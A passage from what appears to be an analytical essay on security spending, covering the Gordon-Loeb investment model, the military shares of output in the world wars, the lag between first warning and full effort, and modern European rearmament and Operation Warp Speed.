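5. The expression f·e^(−f) is largest when f = 1, where it equals 1/e. So z is at most vL/e.

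The 37 percent limit may not hold for breach functions outside that family. Gordon and Loeb had left open whether some limit applied to every function that met their assumptions. Jan Willemson's *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) partly answered this question by constructing a function for which optimal spending reaches 50 percent of the expected loss. After relaxing the assumptions slightly, Willemson found others for which it comes arbitrarily close to 100 percent. In the same year, Kjell Hausken studied S-shaped functions, where returns on spending start low and rise before they fall. The 37 percent limit doesn't hold for these either.

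The 37 percent limit can fail for defences that work only when they are complete. Suppose a firm with an expected loss of $5 million can remove the whole risk by replacing an old system for $4.9 million, and replacing half of the system achieves nothing. The replacement is worth buying, even though it costs 98 percent of the expected loss. Similarly, if containing a misaligned AI system required shutting down every copy, the limit would be little help in deciding how much to spend on containment.

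The limit is a share of expected loss, though people also misread it as a share of a budget. Expected loss is much less certain than revenue or IT spending, but a firm's security spending can be used with the limit to calculate a minimum for it. If a firm is right to spend 0.69 percent of its revenue on security, its expected loss with no security spending must be at least 1.9 percent of revenue. If its circumstances resemble the worked example, where the best spending is 12 percent of expected loss, that loss is closer to 6 percent of revenue.

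Gordon and Loeb's model also takes v as given, like the chance of a storm. Human attackers choose their targets, and may move to a neighbour when one firm improves its defences or try harder when the prize is larger. Because the model has one firm deciding alone against a threat that doesn't respond, it suits automated attacks on everyone better than attacks by a determined opponent.

### Losses that fall on other people

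A breach often hurts people outside the firm. Customers lose their data, and suppliers and clients may have to stop work. A firm that looks only at its own costs leaves these losses out of L. If the firm in the worked example bears only $2 million of the $10 million loss, αvL is 10 and the firm spends about $216,000, a little over a third of what it would spend if it bore the full loss.

| Part of the $10 million loss that the firm bears | What the firm spends | Chance of a breach | Spending plus everyone's expected loss |
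|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $607,000 | 7% | $1.31 million |
| 50% | $400,000 | 10% | $1.40 million |
| 20% | $216,000 | 16% | $1.80 million |
| 5% | $58,000 | 32% | $3.22 million |
| 2% | nothing | 50% | $5.00 million |

As a firm's share of the loss shrinks, its spending at first falls more slowly than that share. A firm that bears half of the damage still spends two thirds of the best amount, and the total cost hardly changes. When the firm's share drops below about a fifth, the total cost rises quickly. At 2 percent the firm spends nothing, although society would gain from the first $607,000 of spending.

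The firm in the third row is acting in its own interest by spending $216,000 rather than $607,000. The increase would cost it $391,000 and reduce its expected losses by about $175,000. Other people would save about $699,000, more than enough to pay for the increase, but the firm has no reason to spend more unless they pay, or a law or contract makes it liable for more of the damage. Free-riding among defenders has a similar cause, since each pays for protection that partly benefits others.

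Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, added such outside losses to the model in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015). They found that counting them raises the best level of spending by at most 37 percent of the expected outside loss. In the example, the expected outside loss is $4 million, so the limit on the increase is about $1.47 million. The actual increase is $391,000. This limit depends on the same kind of breach function as the original limit, so a defence that works only when complete could justify a larger increase.

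Some of the flat budgets in IANS's survey could reflect firms ignoring losses that fall on others, but the survey can't show how much because it doesn't record who bears the losses. Only 11 percent of IANS's respondents in 2025 said that they had adequate staff. However, security chiefs have an obvious interest in reporting shortages, and a team can be too small for its workload even when the firm is spending the amount that minimises its own costs. The gap between what a firm should spend for itself and what it should spend for everyone is likely to be widest where one breach can spread to many organisations, as when attackers tamper with software that thousands of companies use.

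## Finding how high the share goes in war

During the Second World War, several states spent more than half their output on fighting. The economic historian Mark Harrison compared the military burdens of six great powers between 1939 and 1944 in *The economics of World War II*. The table gives each country's peak military share of output and its income per head just before the war.

| Country | Peak share of national output | Year | Income per head in 1938, in 1990 dollars |
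|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 76% | 1944 | 2,356 |
| Germany | 70% | 1943 | 5,126 |
| Soviet Union | 61% | 1942 and 1943 | 2,150 |
| United Kingdom | 55% | 1943 | 5,983 |
| United States | 42% | 1943 and 1944 | 6,134 |
| Italy | 23% | 1941 | 3,244 |

Harrison thinks Germany probably reached three quarters in 1944, but its national accounts are unreliable after 1943.

Harrison's figures use slightly different denominators. The American, German and Soviet figures are shares of gross national product (GNP), which is GDP plus net income from abroad. The Japanese and Italian figures are shares of GDP. The British figure is a share of net national expenditure, which leaves out spending that only replaces worn-out equipment. This smaller denominator makes the British share somewhat too high to compare directly with the others.

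### What counts as war spending

Military spending in these figures covers soldiers' pay and upkeep as well as weapons. Part of it replaces ordinary consumption, because the army feeds, clothes and houses millions of men whose households would otherwise pay for this. When the military share rises by ten percentage points, civilian living standards therefore fall by less than ten points.

Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, reports that in 1942 Germany spent about as much on military pay as on munitions, while the Soviet Union spent 2.6 times as much on munitions as on pay and the United States 3.9 times. Germany's high share thus paid for a large army with relatively few new weapons per soldier.

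Foreign supplies complicate the figures more. Under the Lend-Lease programme, the United States sent its allies weapons, food and other goods. It counted a tank sent to Britain as its own military spending, and Britain then counted the same tank again. Harrison separates what each country's war effort used from what the country supplied itself:

| Country | Peak share used in its own war effort | Peak share it supplied itself |
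|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 76% | 66% |
| Germany | 76% | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 47% |
| United States | 47% | 54% |

These are shares of net national product, which leaves out indirect taxes and wear on equipment, so most are higher than the shares in the first table. The same American spending in 1944 was 42 percent of gross product and 54 percent of net product. Britain's share is higher than that of the United States if one counts everything British forces used, but lower if one counts only what each country supplied.

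Germany's outside supplies came mostly from conquest. In 1943 its net imports equalled 16 percent of its national income, and it took 30 to 40 percent of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway. The import figures leave out the 7.5 million prisoners of war and forced labourers Germany was using by 1944.

The Soviet correction in the table is probably too large. Harrison (2005), in *The USSR and Total War*, puts Allied aid at about 5 percent of Soviet output in 1942 and 10 percent in 1943 and 1944, roughly half the earlier estimate.

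Subtracting net imports from the shares in the first table, using the newer figure for aid to the Soviet Union, leaves about 56 percent for the Soviet Union, 54 percent for Germany and 45 percent for Britain. The United States stays at 42 percent. These results are rough because the denominators don't match exactly. They are still a better guide than the headline peaks for a majority that holds nearly all resources, because it couldn't get much help from outside.

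### Controlled prices and idle workers

Wartime governments fixed many prices, which could make the measured military shares too high. If a shop has to sell rationed meat for half of what people would pay, civilian output looks smaller than it is, so the military's share looks larger.

Measuring the share in constant prices is a partial check if the base year is more normal. American war spending in 1944 was 41.9 percent of GNP in current prices, 39.9 percent in 1939 prices and 45 percent in 1958 prices. The German share for 1943 is 70 percent in both current and constant prices, but this is weaker evidence because Harrison had to assume that the prices of war goods moved like those of government purchases in general.

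The choice between prewar and current prices matters a great deal for the Soviet Union. Suppose a country makes 80 units of civilian goods and 20 weapons before a war, all priced at 1. During the war it makes 40 units of civilian goods and 60 weapons, so the military share is 60 percent at prewar prices. If mass production has halved the price of weapons and shortages have doubled the price of civilian goods, the weapons are worth 30 and the civilian goods 80 at current prices, which makes the military share 27 percent.

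Soviet prices moved in these directions, and the Soviet share in current prices was far below the 61 percent that Harrison reports in constant prices. In his lecture slides *World War II*, Harrison (2019) explains that current prices measure a country's willingness to sacrifice other uses, while constant prices measure changes in volume. Only current-price figures exist for Japan and Italy, so nobody knows whether Japan's 76 percent overstates the volume of its effort.

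Counting workers avoids the problem of prices. Harrison cites an estimate that 40 percent of American workers and 55 percent of British workers were in the armed forces or war work by June 1944. The spending shares for that year were 42 and 53 percent. Because the two measures are so close, price controls can't account for much of the American and British spending shares. Low pay for conscripts instead makes the spending shares too low, because military budgets then understate what those men could have produced as civilians.

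Another problem is that a country with idle workers can put them to work making shells without giving up much else. The American economy came out of the 1930s with many people unemployed. American output grew by about half between the outbreak of war and the peak of the war effort, and this growth covered roughly two thirds of the increase in war spending. Growth covered just over half of the increase in Britain, up to a third in Germany, and none in the Soviet Union, where output fell.

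The objection is therefore wrong about the size of the war effort, since shells made by people who used to be unemployed are as useful as any others. But it is right about sacrifice. American household consumption rose during the war, so the 42 percent is poor evidence that a population will accept severe hardship to defend itself. A defender whose workers and machines are already busy would have to give up much more to reach the same share.

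Multiplying a peak share by prewar resources also misstates the war effort if output has changed since. American output in 1944 was about 1.7 times its 1939 level, so a share of 45 percent in constant prices equalled 78 percent of 1939 output, and the calculation would understate the effort by two fifths. Soviet output in 1942 was about a third below its 1940 level, so a share of 61 percent equalled only 40 percent of prewar output, and the calculation would overstate the effort by half.

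### What limits mobilization

A society has to keep its people alive and its equipment working before it can spend anything on a war. If this upkeep costs a fixed amount per person, the limit is

highest possible share = 1 − (upkeep per head ÷ income per head)

If upkeep took $800 a head, a figure chosen only for illustration, a country with an income of $800 a head could spend nothing on war. At their prewar incomes, the Soviet Union could spend at most 63 percent of its income and Britain 87 percent.

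Britain's colonies, excluding self-governing dominions such as Canada, came close to this last case. Broadberry and Harrison (2005), in *The Economics of World War I*, point out that in 1913 the colonies had eight times Britain's population and a similar total income. But their average income was below $700, and most of it went on subsistence. Two defenders with equal total resources can therefore have very different amounts to spare.

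Most countries stopped well short of the limit in the formula, and Italy stopped very far short. A state also has to get hold of the surplus, which proved hard in countries with many peasants. In the First World War, mobilization in these countries set off a chain of events:

1. The army took young men and horses from the farms.
2. Factories switched to weapons and uniforms, so peasants could buy little with the money they earned from selling food.
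3. Peasants sold less and ate more of what they grew.
4. Food prices rose in the towns.
5. Governments tried to buy food at low fixed prices, which gave peasants even less reason to sell.

Russia, Austria-Hungary and Germany all went through some version of this, and their cities went hungry while there was still food in the countryside. Britain and the United States paid their farmers more, and the farmers grew more.

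Stalin had learned from Russia's collapse in 1917. By the next war, the Soviet state had forced peasants into collective farms and could take their grain directly, so soldiers and war workers ate first and peasants got what was left. This helps explain how the Soviet Union reached a security share of 61 percent with a lower income per head than Italy. However, Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, calls collectivized agriculture a disaster for peacetime development.

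Countries farther from the fighting also mobilized less, at least in the First World War. Canada and Australia were rich, but their government spending never reached a sixth of national income. Broadberry and Harrison also compared the share of men aged 15 to 49 that 19 countries and colonies mobilized. An extra $1,000 of income per head was associated with a share about 7 percentage points higher. Being in Europe but across the sea from the war was associated with a share 27 points lower than being at the front, and being on another continent with a share a further 27 points lower.

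In the Second World War, distance from the front still reduced the number of soldiers but no longer held down spending. Being close to the front did not always raise spending either. Italy's spending share fell slightly, to 21 percent, in the year the Allies invaded.

Harrison attributes the weak Italian effort mainly to the loss of imports. Italy and Japan depended on foreign fuel and raw materials, and Allied blockades cut these off. Britain also depended on imports, but it kept its sea routes open and received food and weapons from North America. Japan's share did, however, eventually reach 76 percent, in a desperate final effort that ended in economic collapse.

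*Why the Rich Won* also tests several of these factors together, using 14 cases from the two world wars. Income per head, distance, a marker for which war it was and a marker for the Soviet command economy account for 82 percent of the variation in how much each country's spending share rose during its first full year of fighting. Without the Soviet marker, the figure is 43 percent. That marker applies to a single case, so it fits that case perfectly by construction. The result is good evidence that income mattered among market economies, but it does not show which feature of the Soviet Union made it an exception.

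Two other conditions confined these shares to a short period of history. Before 1914, Harrison argues, most people were too poor to be taxed so heavily, and governments lacked the literate officials, telegraphs and typewriters to direct whole economies. After 1945, nuclear weapons let states buy devastating force for a few billion dollars. A low share in a modern war may therefore mean that the decisive weapons are cheap.

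### When mobilization goes too far

The Soviet Union in 1942 shows the danger of pushing the share too high. The German invasion had cut output by about a third, and military spending was still rising. By the figures above, the output left for civilian uses was about a third of its 1940 level. There were fewer people to support, because Germany had occupied land where more than 60 million had lived, but living standards still fell by roughly 40 percent at the lowest point, and millions died of hunger.

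Harrison argues that the Soviet economy was probably producing too little to maintain both the army and the civilian population. The army kept growing, while the population and the stock of civilian equipment shrank. Weapons factories need coal, steel and food for their workers, so a country can do this only for a while. Harrison doubts that the Soviet Union could have kept up its 1942 effort for more than a year.

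*The USSR and Total War* explains the risk of collapse with a simple model. Each citizen chooses between working for the war effort and looking after themselves, for instance by stealing food or leaving a war job. When few people steal, theft beyond a certain point brings little gain because the state punishes it, and most people keep working. But theft reduces output, which makes defeat more likely. Once defeat looks likely enough, serving the country brings little reward, and people have reason to take whatever they might keep under the occupier. Past this tipping point, each person who abandons the war effort gives others more reason to do the same, and the war effort collapses.

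Soviet citizens began to act this way. Crowds looted in Moscow in October 1941, when they wrongly believed that Stalin had left, and some farmers secretly agreed how to divide up collective land. Stalin responded with harsh punishments, including shooting soldiers who retreated without orders. Hitler unintentionally helped Stalin by offering Russians almost nothing if they gave up. Harrison thinks that Allied aid, though only about 5 percent of output that year, also moved the country away from the tipping point.

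Nobody can measure how close the Soviet Union came to collapse. The invasion did much of the damage that made its military share so hard to bear. The British spent 55 percent on the military without a comparable crisis because they were richer and their output had grown. The amount left for each civilian is probably a better warning sign of collapse than the military share.

British planners managed this balance deliberately. The highest mobilization they could sustain was about one soldier and one defence worker for every two people in civilian jobs, which put half of the total in uniform or war work. In March 1941 Churchill limited the ground forces to two million men so that the army would not take the workers who supplied it.

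Overreach also wastes money. In 1917 a German minister complained that the military's weapons programme had filled the country with factories that had no coal or workers. American officers similarly warned in 1942 that a rush of orders could produce tanks without guns and planes without bombsights. The United States could absorb such mistakes, but in Germany they contributed to the economic decline that weakened its armies. The last ten percentage points of a peak share may therefore have added less useful effort than the first ten.

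### Wars that took a smaller share

The share of income spent on the First World War was closer to that of the Second than is often assumed. By 1917 government spending had reached nearly 60 percent of national income in Britain and Germany and nearly half in France. These figures include civilian spending, so the military shares were lower, but Harrison concludes that the main combatants in both world wars could devote more than half of their income to fighting. Austria-Hungary, which was poorer, spent at most a third of its income on its military, and that share had fallen to a quarter by 1917–18.

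The United States spent much less. Broadberry and Harrison put its own war effort at 17 percent of GDP at the peak, with another 5 percent lent to its allies. Hugh Rockoff (2005) similarly estimates in *Until it's Over, Over There* that the war took a fifth or more of the nation's resources in 1918.

Later American wars took even less. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) describes the increases for Korea, Vietnam, the first Gulf War and the wars after 2001 as small compared with that for the Second World War. American defence spending reached roughly 14 percent of GDP during the Korean War and a little over 9 percent during the Vietnam War. Both figures include the forces the United States kept elsewhere for the Cold War, so the fighting itself took a smaller share.

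The share also varied widely among countries at war in 2025. Ukraine spent 40 percent of GDP on its military, up from 3.7 percent in 2016 and the highest share in the world for the fourth year in a row. Israel spent 7.8 percent and Russia 7.5 percent. Russia's military took 20 percent of government spending, the most SIPRI has recorded for the country. Algeria was not fighting a major war but spent 8.8 percent of GDP, more than either Israel or Russia, so a share of 7 or 8 percent is possible without a national emergency.

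Ukraine and Russia are an especially useful comparison because they are fighting the same war. Ukraine could cease to exist as an independent state if it loses, while Russia could withdraw and survive. This probably explains much of the difference between their shares, although Ukraine's smaller economy and foreign support also contribute. The Korean and Vietnam wars fit the same pattern, since losing either would not have ended the United States.

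The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Italy and Austria-Hungary could not raise their shares very far even though they faced defeat, so a threat to a state's survival is not enough by itself to produce a high share. The United States reached 42 percent in the Second World War although nobody invaded its mainland. But it was rich, and growth paid for most of the increase, so Americans gave up less than one might expect from that share.

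The choice of cases also pushes the Second World War figures upward. Harrison's six powers all stayed in the war long enough to mobilize. France had a larger economy than Japan in 1938, but it surrendered in 1940, and the comparison has no peak figure for it. Poland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Greece and Yugoslavia also fell early. An average over every state whose survival was at stake would probably be well below the average of the six.

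For a defender that relies on its own resources and sees that its survival is at stake, the ceiling is thus 40 to 55 percent, which it would reach only if it had the wealth, administration and time to mobilize. For a serious war that does not threaten the state's existence, the cases here suggest a peak share of 7 to 22 percent.

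## Timing the build-up from first warning to full effort

None of the six great powers in Harrison's yearly figures reached its peak military spending, as a percentage of national output, in the year it entered the war.

| Country | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
| United Kingdom | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
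| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – |
| Soviet Union | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Italy | 8 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 21 | – |
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 |

The Soviet figures are in constant prices and the others are in current prices. Britain's share rose by 29 percentage points between 1939 and 1940, while the United States' share took three years to rise by about as much.

The table gives dates only for the spending, but the build-up lag also includes the steps before and after it. Someone has to notice the threat, the government has to agree that it is one, and legislators have to approve the money. Factories and armed forces then have to turn that money into working defences.

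### How to date each stage

Each stage needs an event that an outsider can look up. These tests work for both Britain and the United States:

| Stage | Test | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the threat | An official body drops an assumption of safety or starts to plan for the threat | March 1932 | August 1939 |
| Agreeing that it is one | The government commits itself to rearmament or war | Autumn 1934 | December 1941 |
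| Voting the money | The government or legislature approves spending well above the usual level | Early 1936 | Summer 1940 |
| Building working defences | Munitions output reaches four fifths of its wartime peak | Spring 1942 | Spring 1943 |

The stages can overlap or occur in a different order. Congress voted large increases in military funding after France fell in 1940, when the United States was still trying to stay out of the war. The threshold of four fifths of peak output is arbitrary, but it is easier to date reliably than the peak itself, because output rises slowly near the top and one good quarter can determine the date of the peak.

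By these dates, Britain took ten years to go from first warning to full effort, and the United States took three years and eight months. The American figure is shorter partly because its count starts only about three weeks before the war in Europe. From their entry into the war, Britain took about two years and eight months and the United States sixteen months.

The right starting point depends on the threat. If the first clear warning is an attack, the shorter figures apply. If it is a disputed sign of possible trouble years later, the British ten years are a better guide. It is easy to start counting too early, because someone nearly always gave a warning that looks obvious in hindsight. Counting from the first official response avoids this, but leaves out any time officials spent ignoring good evidence.

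### Britain and the Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British government told its armed forces to budget assuming that the empire would fight no great war for ten years. This became known as the Ten Year Rule. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then finance minister, persuaded the government's military planning committee to make the ten years restart each day, according to Duncan Weldon's essay *The fourth arm of defence* in Engelsberg Ideas.

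Such a rule can make sense if, for example, rearming takes eight years and a warning always comes ten years before a war, because a state can then save its money until the warning. But governments know neither number in advance. Making the rule rolling also removed its 1929 end date, so it stayed in force until someone argued successfully for ending it.

The Cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan had attacked Manchuria and seven and a half years before war with Germany. Britain was in a depression, and the Cabinet added that the decision did not justify raising military spending without regard to the economy. Officials were discussing Germany as a possible enemy by mid-1933, and in autumn 1934 the Cabinet decided to make up the forces' accumulated shortages within five years.

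Even then, rearmament stayed on a peacetime scale until the end of 1938, according to *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of the official history of British war production. The government hoped to deter war, so at first it put front-line forces that looked impressive on paper ahead of reserves. Early in 1935 two ministers visited the Continent and came back convinced that Hitler was serious. The government's immediate financial response was an extra £1 million in May.

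Britain then increased defence funding in stages. The Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, dates the plan for a £400 million defence loan to 1935, but the government didn't launch it until 1937. Yearly spending on equipment rose from £37 million in the year to March 1934 to £273 million in the year to March 1939. Total military spending rose from 2.8 percent of GDP in 1934–35 to 7.7 percent in 1938–39, which Weldon calls the largest peacetime increase in British history.

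The Treasury had a serious argument for limiting spending, as it did for most of this period. Britain expected to win a long war by outlasting Germany, so its finances and industry were military resources, a "fourth arm" beside the army, navy and air force. Spending too much too early could have weakened them. Weldon is fairly sympathetic to this view. The official history is more critical, because nobody had measured how much rearmament the economy could bear and many workers were still unemployed. On that evidence, Britain could probably have rearmed faster from 1936.

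Britain had a better reason to wait in 1934 and 1935. Aircraft design was changing quickly, and the Spitfire and other modern types were not ready. A large order then would have filled the squadrons with planes that were soon obsolete. A defender can avoid this problem by paying for factories first and choosing the weapons later, and Britain did some of this by building "shadow factories" as a reserve.

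By early 1938 factory capacity had replaced money as the main limit on the air force. In February 1936 the Cabinet had approved more than 8,000 new aircraft over three years. Two years later manufacturers had delivered 4,500, and about 3,000 of those came from earlier orders. But in the first half of 1939 factories made almost four times as many military aircraft as a year before. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, 6 of the 26 fighter squadrons available for home defence had the most modern fighters. A year later 26 of 39 did.

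The share of output Britain devoted to security then jumped from 15 percent in 1939 to 44 percent in 1940. By then the government had already settled most of the arguments, expanded the aircraft factories and printed the ration books, so an estimate based only on the jump would wrongly suggest that a state can mobilize in a year.

### The United States and its unused plans

American officers studied industrial mobilization throughout the 1920s and 1930s. The attempt in 1917 had gone so badly that American troops fought largely with French and British munitions. Yet the government did not use the officers' plans when war came again.

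Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization* gives several reasons. The planners assumed that mobilization would begin on a single day, when the country declared war, but it began gradually in peacetime. They also wanted to give officers more power over the economy than President Roosevelt would accept. Congress had kept the planning staff small, and the last plan was only 18 pages long.

Roosevelt instead created one agency after another. The first, in August 1939, studied the options, and three more followed before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, but all four failed. He created the agency that finally supervised the whole effort in May 1943, when munitions output had already passed four fifths of its peak. The confusion in Washington therefore can't have been the main limit on production, although Gropman thinks it kept output lower than it could have been.

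Carmakers also hesitated because they did not want to lose customers to rivals that kept making cars. According to Tassava's history of the American war economy, they converted fully to war production only in 1942 and began to contribute substantially to aircraft production in 1943. Merchant shipbuilding expanded much earlier because a federal commission, founded in 1936, was already paying for new shipyards. American yards had built 71 ships between 1930 and 1936, and the yards the commission sponsored built 106 between 1938 and 1940.

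During World War II, the US government paid for factories and machine tools and let private firms run them, according to Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*. This removed much of the risk for firms that feared having too much capacity after the war. Output of explosives and ammunition rose fivefold between 1941 and 1942.

### How far output trailed spending

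Economists have measured munitions output separately from spending, so the two can be compared. For Britain, *A volume index of the total munitions output of the United Kingdom* (Harrison, 1989) combines army equipment, aircraft and warships into a quarterly index. For the United States, *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (Harrison, 2000) fits a curve to official production figures. The table shows both countries' spending shares and output as percentages of their wartime peaks.

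| Year | British spending share | British munitions | American spending share | American munitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 80% | 38% | 5% | 2% |
| 1941 | 96% | 49% | 26% | 11% |
| 1942 | 95% | 78% | 74% | 44% |
| 1943 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 87% |

The British munitions figures are yearly averages, except the 1940 figure, which covers only the second half of the year. The American figures are mid-year values from the fitted curve.

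British spending reached four fifths of its peak share in 1940, but munitions output didn't reach four fifths of its peak until spring 1942, nearly two years later. Much of the early money went on things other than finished weapons, such as soldiers' pay. When Britain ordered weapons from the United States, its dollars went first into building American factories.

The American gap is smaller than it looks because national output was still growing. In 1942 the military share was 74 percent of its peak, but output was about a fifth below its 1944 level, so military spending was only about 58 percent of its peak. Munitions were at 44 percent and reached 58 percent about four months later on Harrison's curve. British output grew less during the war, so growth explains less of the British gap.

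Harrison used a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off near a ceiling:

output as a fraction of its peak = k ÷ (1 + e^(a + bt))

Here t is the time in years, measured from the peak and negative before it. The ceiling is k, while a shifts the curve in time and b sets its steepness. For the United States, k is 1.0763, a is −2.3103, b is −1.7974 and the peak is December 1943. With these values, output is 5 percent of its peak at the end of 1940, 23 percent a year later, 67 percent at the end of 1942 and 98 percent at the end of 1943.

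The curve also gives a simple measure of speed, which is the time output takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling. Output is at 10 percent when e^(a + bt) equals 9, and at 90 percent when it equals 1/9. The exponent falls by 2 × ln 9, or about 4.39, between the two, so the time is 4.39 divided by the absolute value of b.

| War effort | Size of b | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
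|---|---|---|
| United States, Second World War | 1.80 | 2.4 |
| Britain, First World War | 1.56 | 2.8 |
| Soviet Union, Second World War | 1.32 | 3.3 |
| Britain, Second World War | 1.01 | 4.4 |

A steep curve does not mean a country was ready early. Britain's curve is the flattest in the table, but British munitions output passed four fifths of its peak a year before American output did because Britain had started sooner. Soviet output was within 5 percent of its peak by the end of 1942, a year and a half after the German invasion, but the Soviet Union had been preparing for much longer. Its defence industry's share of industrial investment rose from 3.3 percent in 1928–29 to more than 30 percent in the plan for 1941.

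Harrison could not fit a sensible curve to German output. Germany's military share more than doubled between 1939 and 1941, but output per worker in its munitions industry fell by a quarter. The aircraft industry took on 50 percent more workers but produced only 15 percent more planes. Harrison attributes the slow build-up mainly to a weak commitment to mass production. In early 1944, German factories were still trying to make 42 types of aircraft, compared with 18 in the Soviet Union. Extra money can take years to produce much extra defence, even in an advanced industrial economy.

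To use such a curve in the formula for useful effort, an estimator can replace the security share with

share at time t = ordinary share + (peak share − ordinary share) × fraction of the build-up completed

Suppose a defender devotes 2.5 percent of its resources to security in ordinary times and 45 percent at its peak, and builds up at the American pace. Sixteen months after the first official response, its share measured by working defences is about 4.5 percent. One year after that point it is 12 percent, after two years 31 percent, and after three years 44 percent. The share measured by budget would rise sooner, but much of that money would have gone into unfinished factories.

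### Whether lags have shortened

European rearmament since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 has been slower than Britain's before the Second World War. Canada and NATO's European members took eleven years to raise their combined spending by 0.9 percentage points of GDP, while Britain added 4.9 points in four years. This gives little support to the idea that modern governments react faster than those of the 1930s because they have better communications and statistics.

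Some countries moved faster than the average. According to SIPRI, Poland's military spending rose from 1.9 percent of GDP in 2016 to 4.5 percent in 2025, Denmark's from 1.2 to 3.3 percent, and Sweden's from 1.1 to 2.5 percent. France's rose only from 1.9 to 2.0 percent. Distance from Russia probably accounts for part of the difference.

Germany shows how a legal limit can delay military spending after a government has agreed on the threat. The "debt brake" in its constitution restricts government borrowing. In 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a reform exempted military spending above 1 percent of GDP from this limit. German military spending grew by 24 percent that year, and the government has promised to raise it to 3.5 percent of GDP by 2029.

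Comparing these increases with the 1930s is a little unfair. European governments after 2014 did not expect a world war, and they could rely on American protection. Weldon thinks 3.5 to 4 percent of GDP would be enough for Europe to defend itself, so a smaller rise than in the 1930s may be appropriate. Weldon objects to the timing, since Britain plans to reach 3.5 percent only in 2035.

Artillery shells make a better test, because Ukraine's need for them was immediate and undisputed. In March 2023 EU governments promised to supply a million shells within a year, but they delivered about half by the deadline. Gosselin-Malo (2023) reported in *Behind Europe's ammo pledge to Ukraine, some manufacturers grow leery* that manufacturers were still asking the EU for clearer guidance a few months after the promise. They wanted to produce quickly but worried about heavy intervention in their market.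 American firms had hesitated in 1940 for similar commercial reasons.

European leaders also disagreed about how far to go. French President Emmanuel Macron called for a "war economy", but other leaders were reluctant to use such language, according to Ruitenberg (2025), in *Europe ponders how to ready industry for war, without being at war*.

Governments and firms were still expanding shell production in late 2026. *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year* (Großwald, 2026) reports that on 12 November France ordered the manufacturer KNDS to raise output at one plant from 60,000 to 150,000 shells a year by 2029. The order came more than four and a half years after the invasion of Ukraine, and the plant may not reach full output until seven years after the invasion. In Germany, a new production line for shell bodies had only reached its pilot series in October, according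 to *Diehl Opens a DiNa 155mm Shell-Body Line at Röthenbach for Nammo's Round* (Großwald, 2026).

Shells need explosives and propellant as well as bodies, and a build-up can go no faster than its scarcest input. *EU begins rolling out major investments in defence industrial capacity* (Cazalet, 2026) describes new EU funding in October 2026 for making explosives and propellant. Governments were therefore still paying to expand production of these inputs in the fifth year of the war.

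Counting deliveries is a better way to date the end of a build-up than relying on announced capacity. In November 2026 the German company Rheinmetall cut its plan from 1.5 million shells a year to about one million, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026). Anyone who had used the earlier figure as a forecast would have overestimated future output by about half.

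American support for Ukraine shows a delay between approving money and paying it out. By the end of 2025 the defence department had disbursed $65.1 billion of its $127 billion, or 51 percent. This is only limited evidence of slow deliveries, because Congress approved the money in several packages and some of it had been available for less than two years. The United States also sent weapons from its own stocks and paid for replacements later, so some weapons reached Ukraine long before the payments appeared in the accounts.

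Countries under attack can still raise their spending very quickly. Ukraine had the world's highest military burden in 2022, the year of the full-scale invasion, a jump similar to Britain's in 1940. The evidence suggests that an attack still removes the political delay within about a year, but factories remain slow to increase output, and countries that are not under attack may take a decade or more to build up.

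### How spending responds to predicted risk

Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012) studied how governments usually react to a rising threat, which individual cases can't show. Their paper, *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, covers 165 countries between 1950 and 2000.

The researchers first estimated each country's risk of entering a deadly military dispute with another state, using only information available beforehand. They then tested how well this predicted risk explained military spending, accounting for factors such as national output, arms races, spending by friendly countries, civil war and conflicts already under way. An increase of one percentage point in the predicted risk was associated with a 3 percent increase in military spending.

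This means 3 percent of the existing budget, not 3 percent of GDP. If a country spends 2 percent of GDP on its military and its predicted risk rises by ten points, its spending rises by about a third, to between 2.6 and 2.7 percent of GDP. That is a clear response, but spending remains far below a wartime share.

The estimate is less reliable for very large changes in risk. British military spending rose about 3.4-fold between 1934–35 and 1938–39. That increase corresponds to a 41-point rise in risk if each point adds 3 percent to the previous total, but a 79-point rise if each point adds 3 percent of the original budget. Both versions fit the headline result equally well for small changes, so the result can't be used to predict how a government would respond if it became nearly certain of an attack.

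The estimate relates spending to risk across many countries and years, but it does not measure how many months pass between a warning and a larger budget. It also concerns disputes between states, which governments have long experience of judging. Governments may respond less to an unfamiliar danger that no ministry is responsible for.

### Why Operation Warp Speed was fast

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and produce COVID-19 vaccines, moved much faster than any of these military build-ups. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Congress approved emergency money in March, and the government announced the programme in May. Regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, eleven months after the genome appeared. By the end of March 2021 Americans had received about 150 million doses.

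Much of the speed came from overlapping steps that normally happen one after another. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March, two months before the programme existed. Companies then made doses while the trials were still running, and the government carried much of the financial risk, since it would have lost the money it had spent on producing any vaccine that failed. This resembles the American decision to pay for weapons factories in the Second World War.

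The programme also depended on decades of research into messenger RNA, the technology behind the first two authorised vaccines, and on studies of related coronaviruses done after earlier outbreaks. Widespread infection during the pandemic shortened the trials, because researchers soon had enough cases to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups.

The programme deserves only part of the credit for the speed. Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, took no American government money for development. But it had an advance order worth nearly $2 billion, so it knew it would have a buyer.

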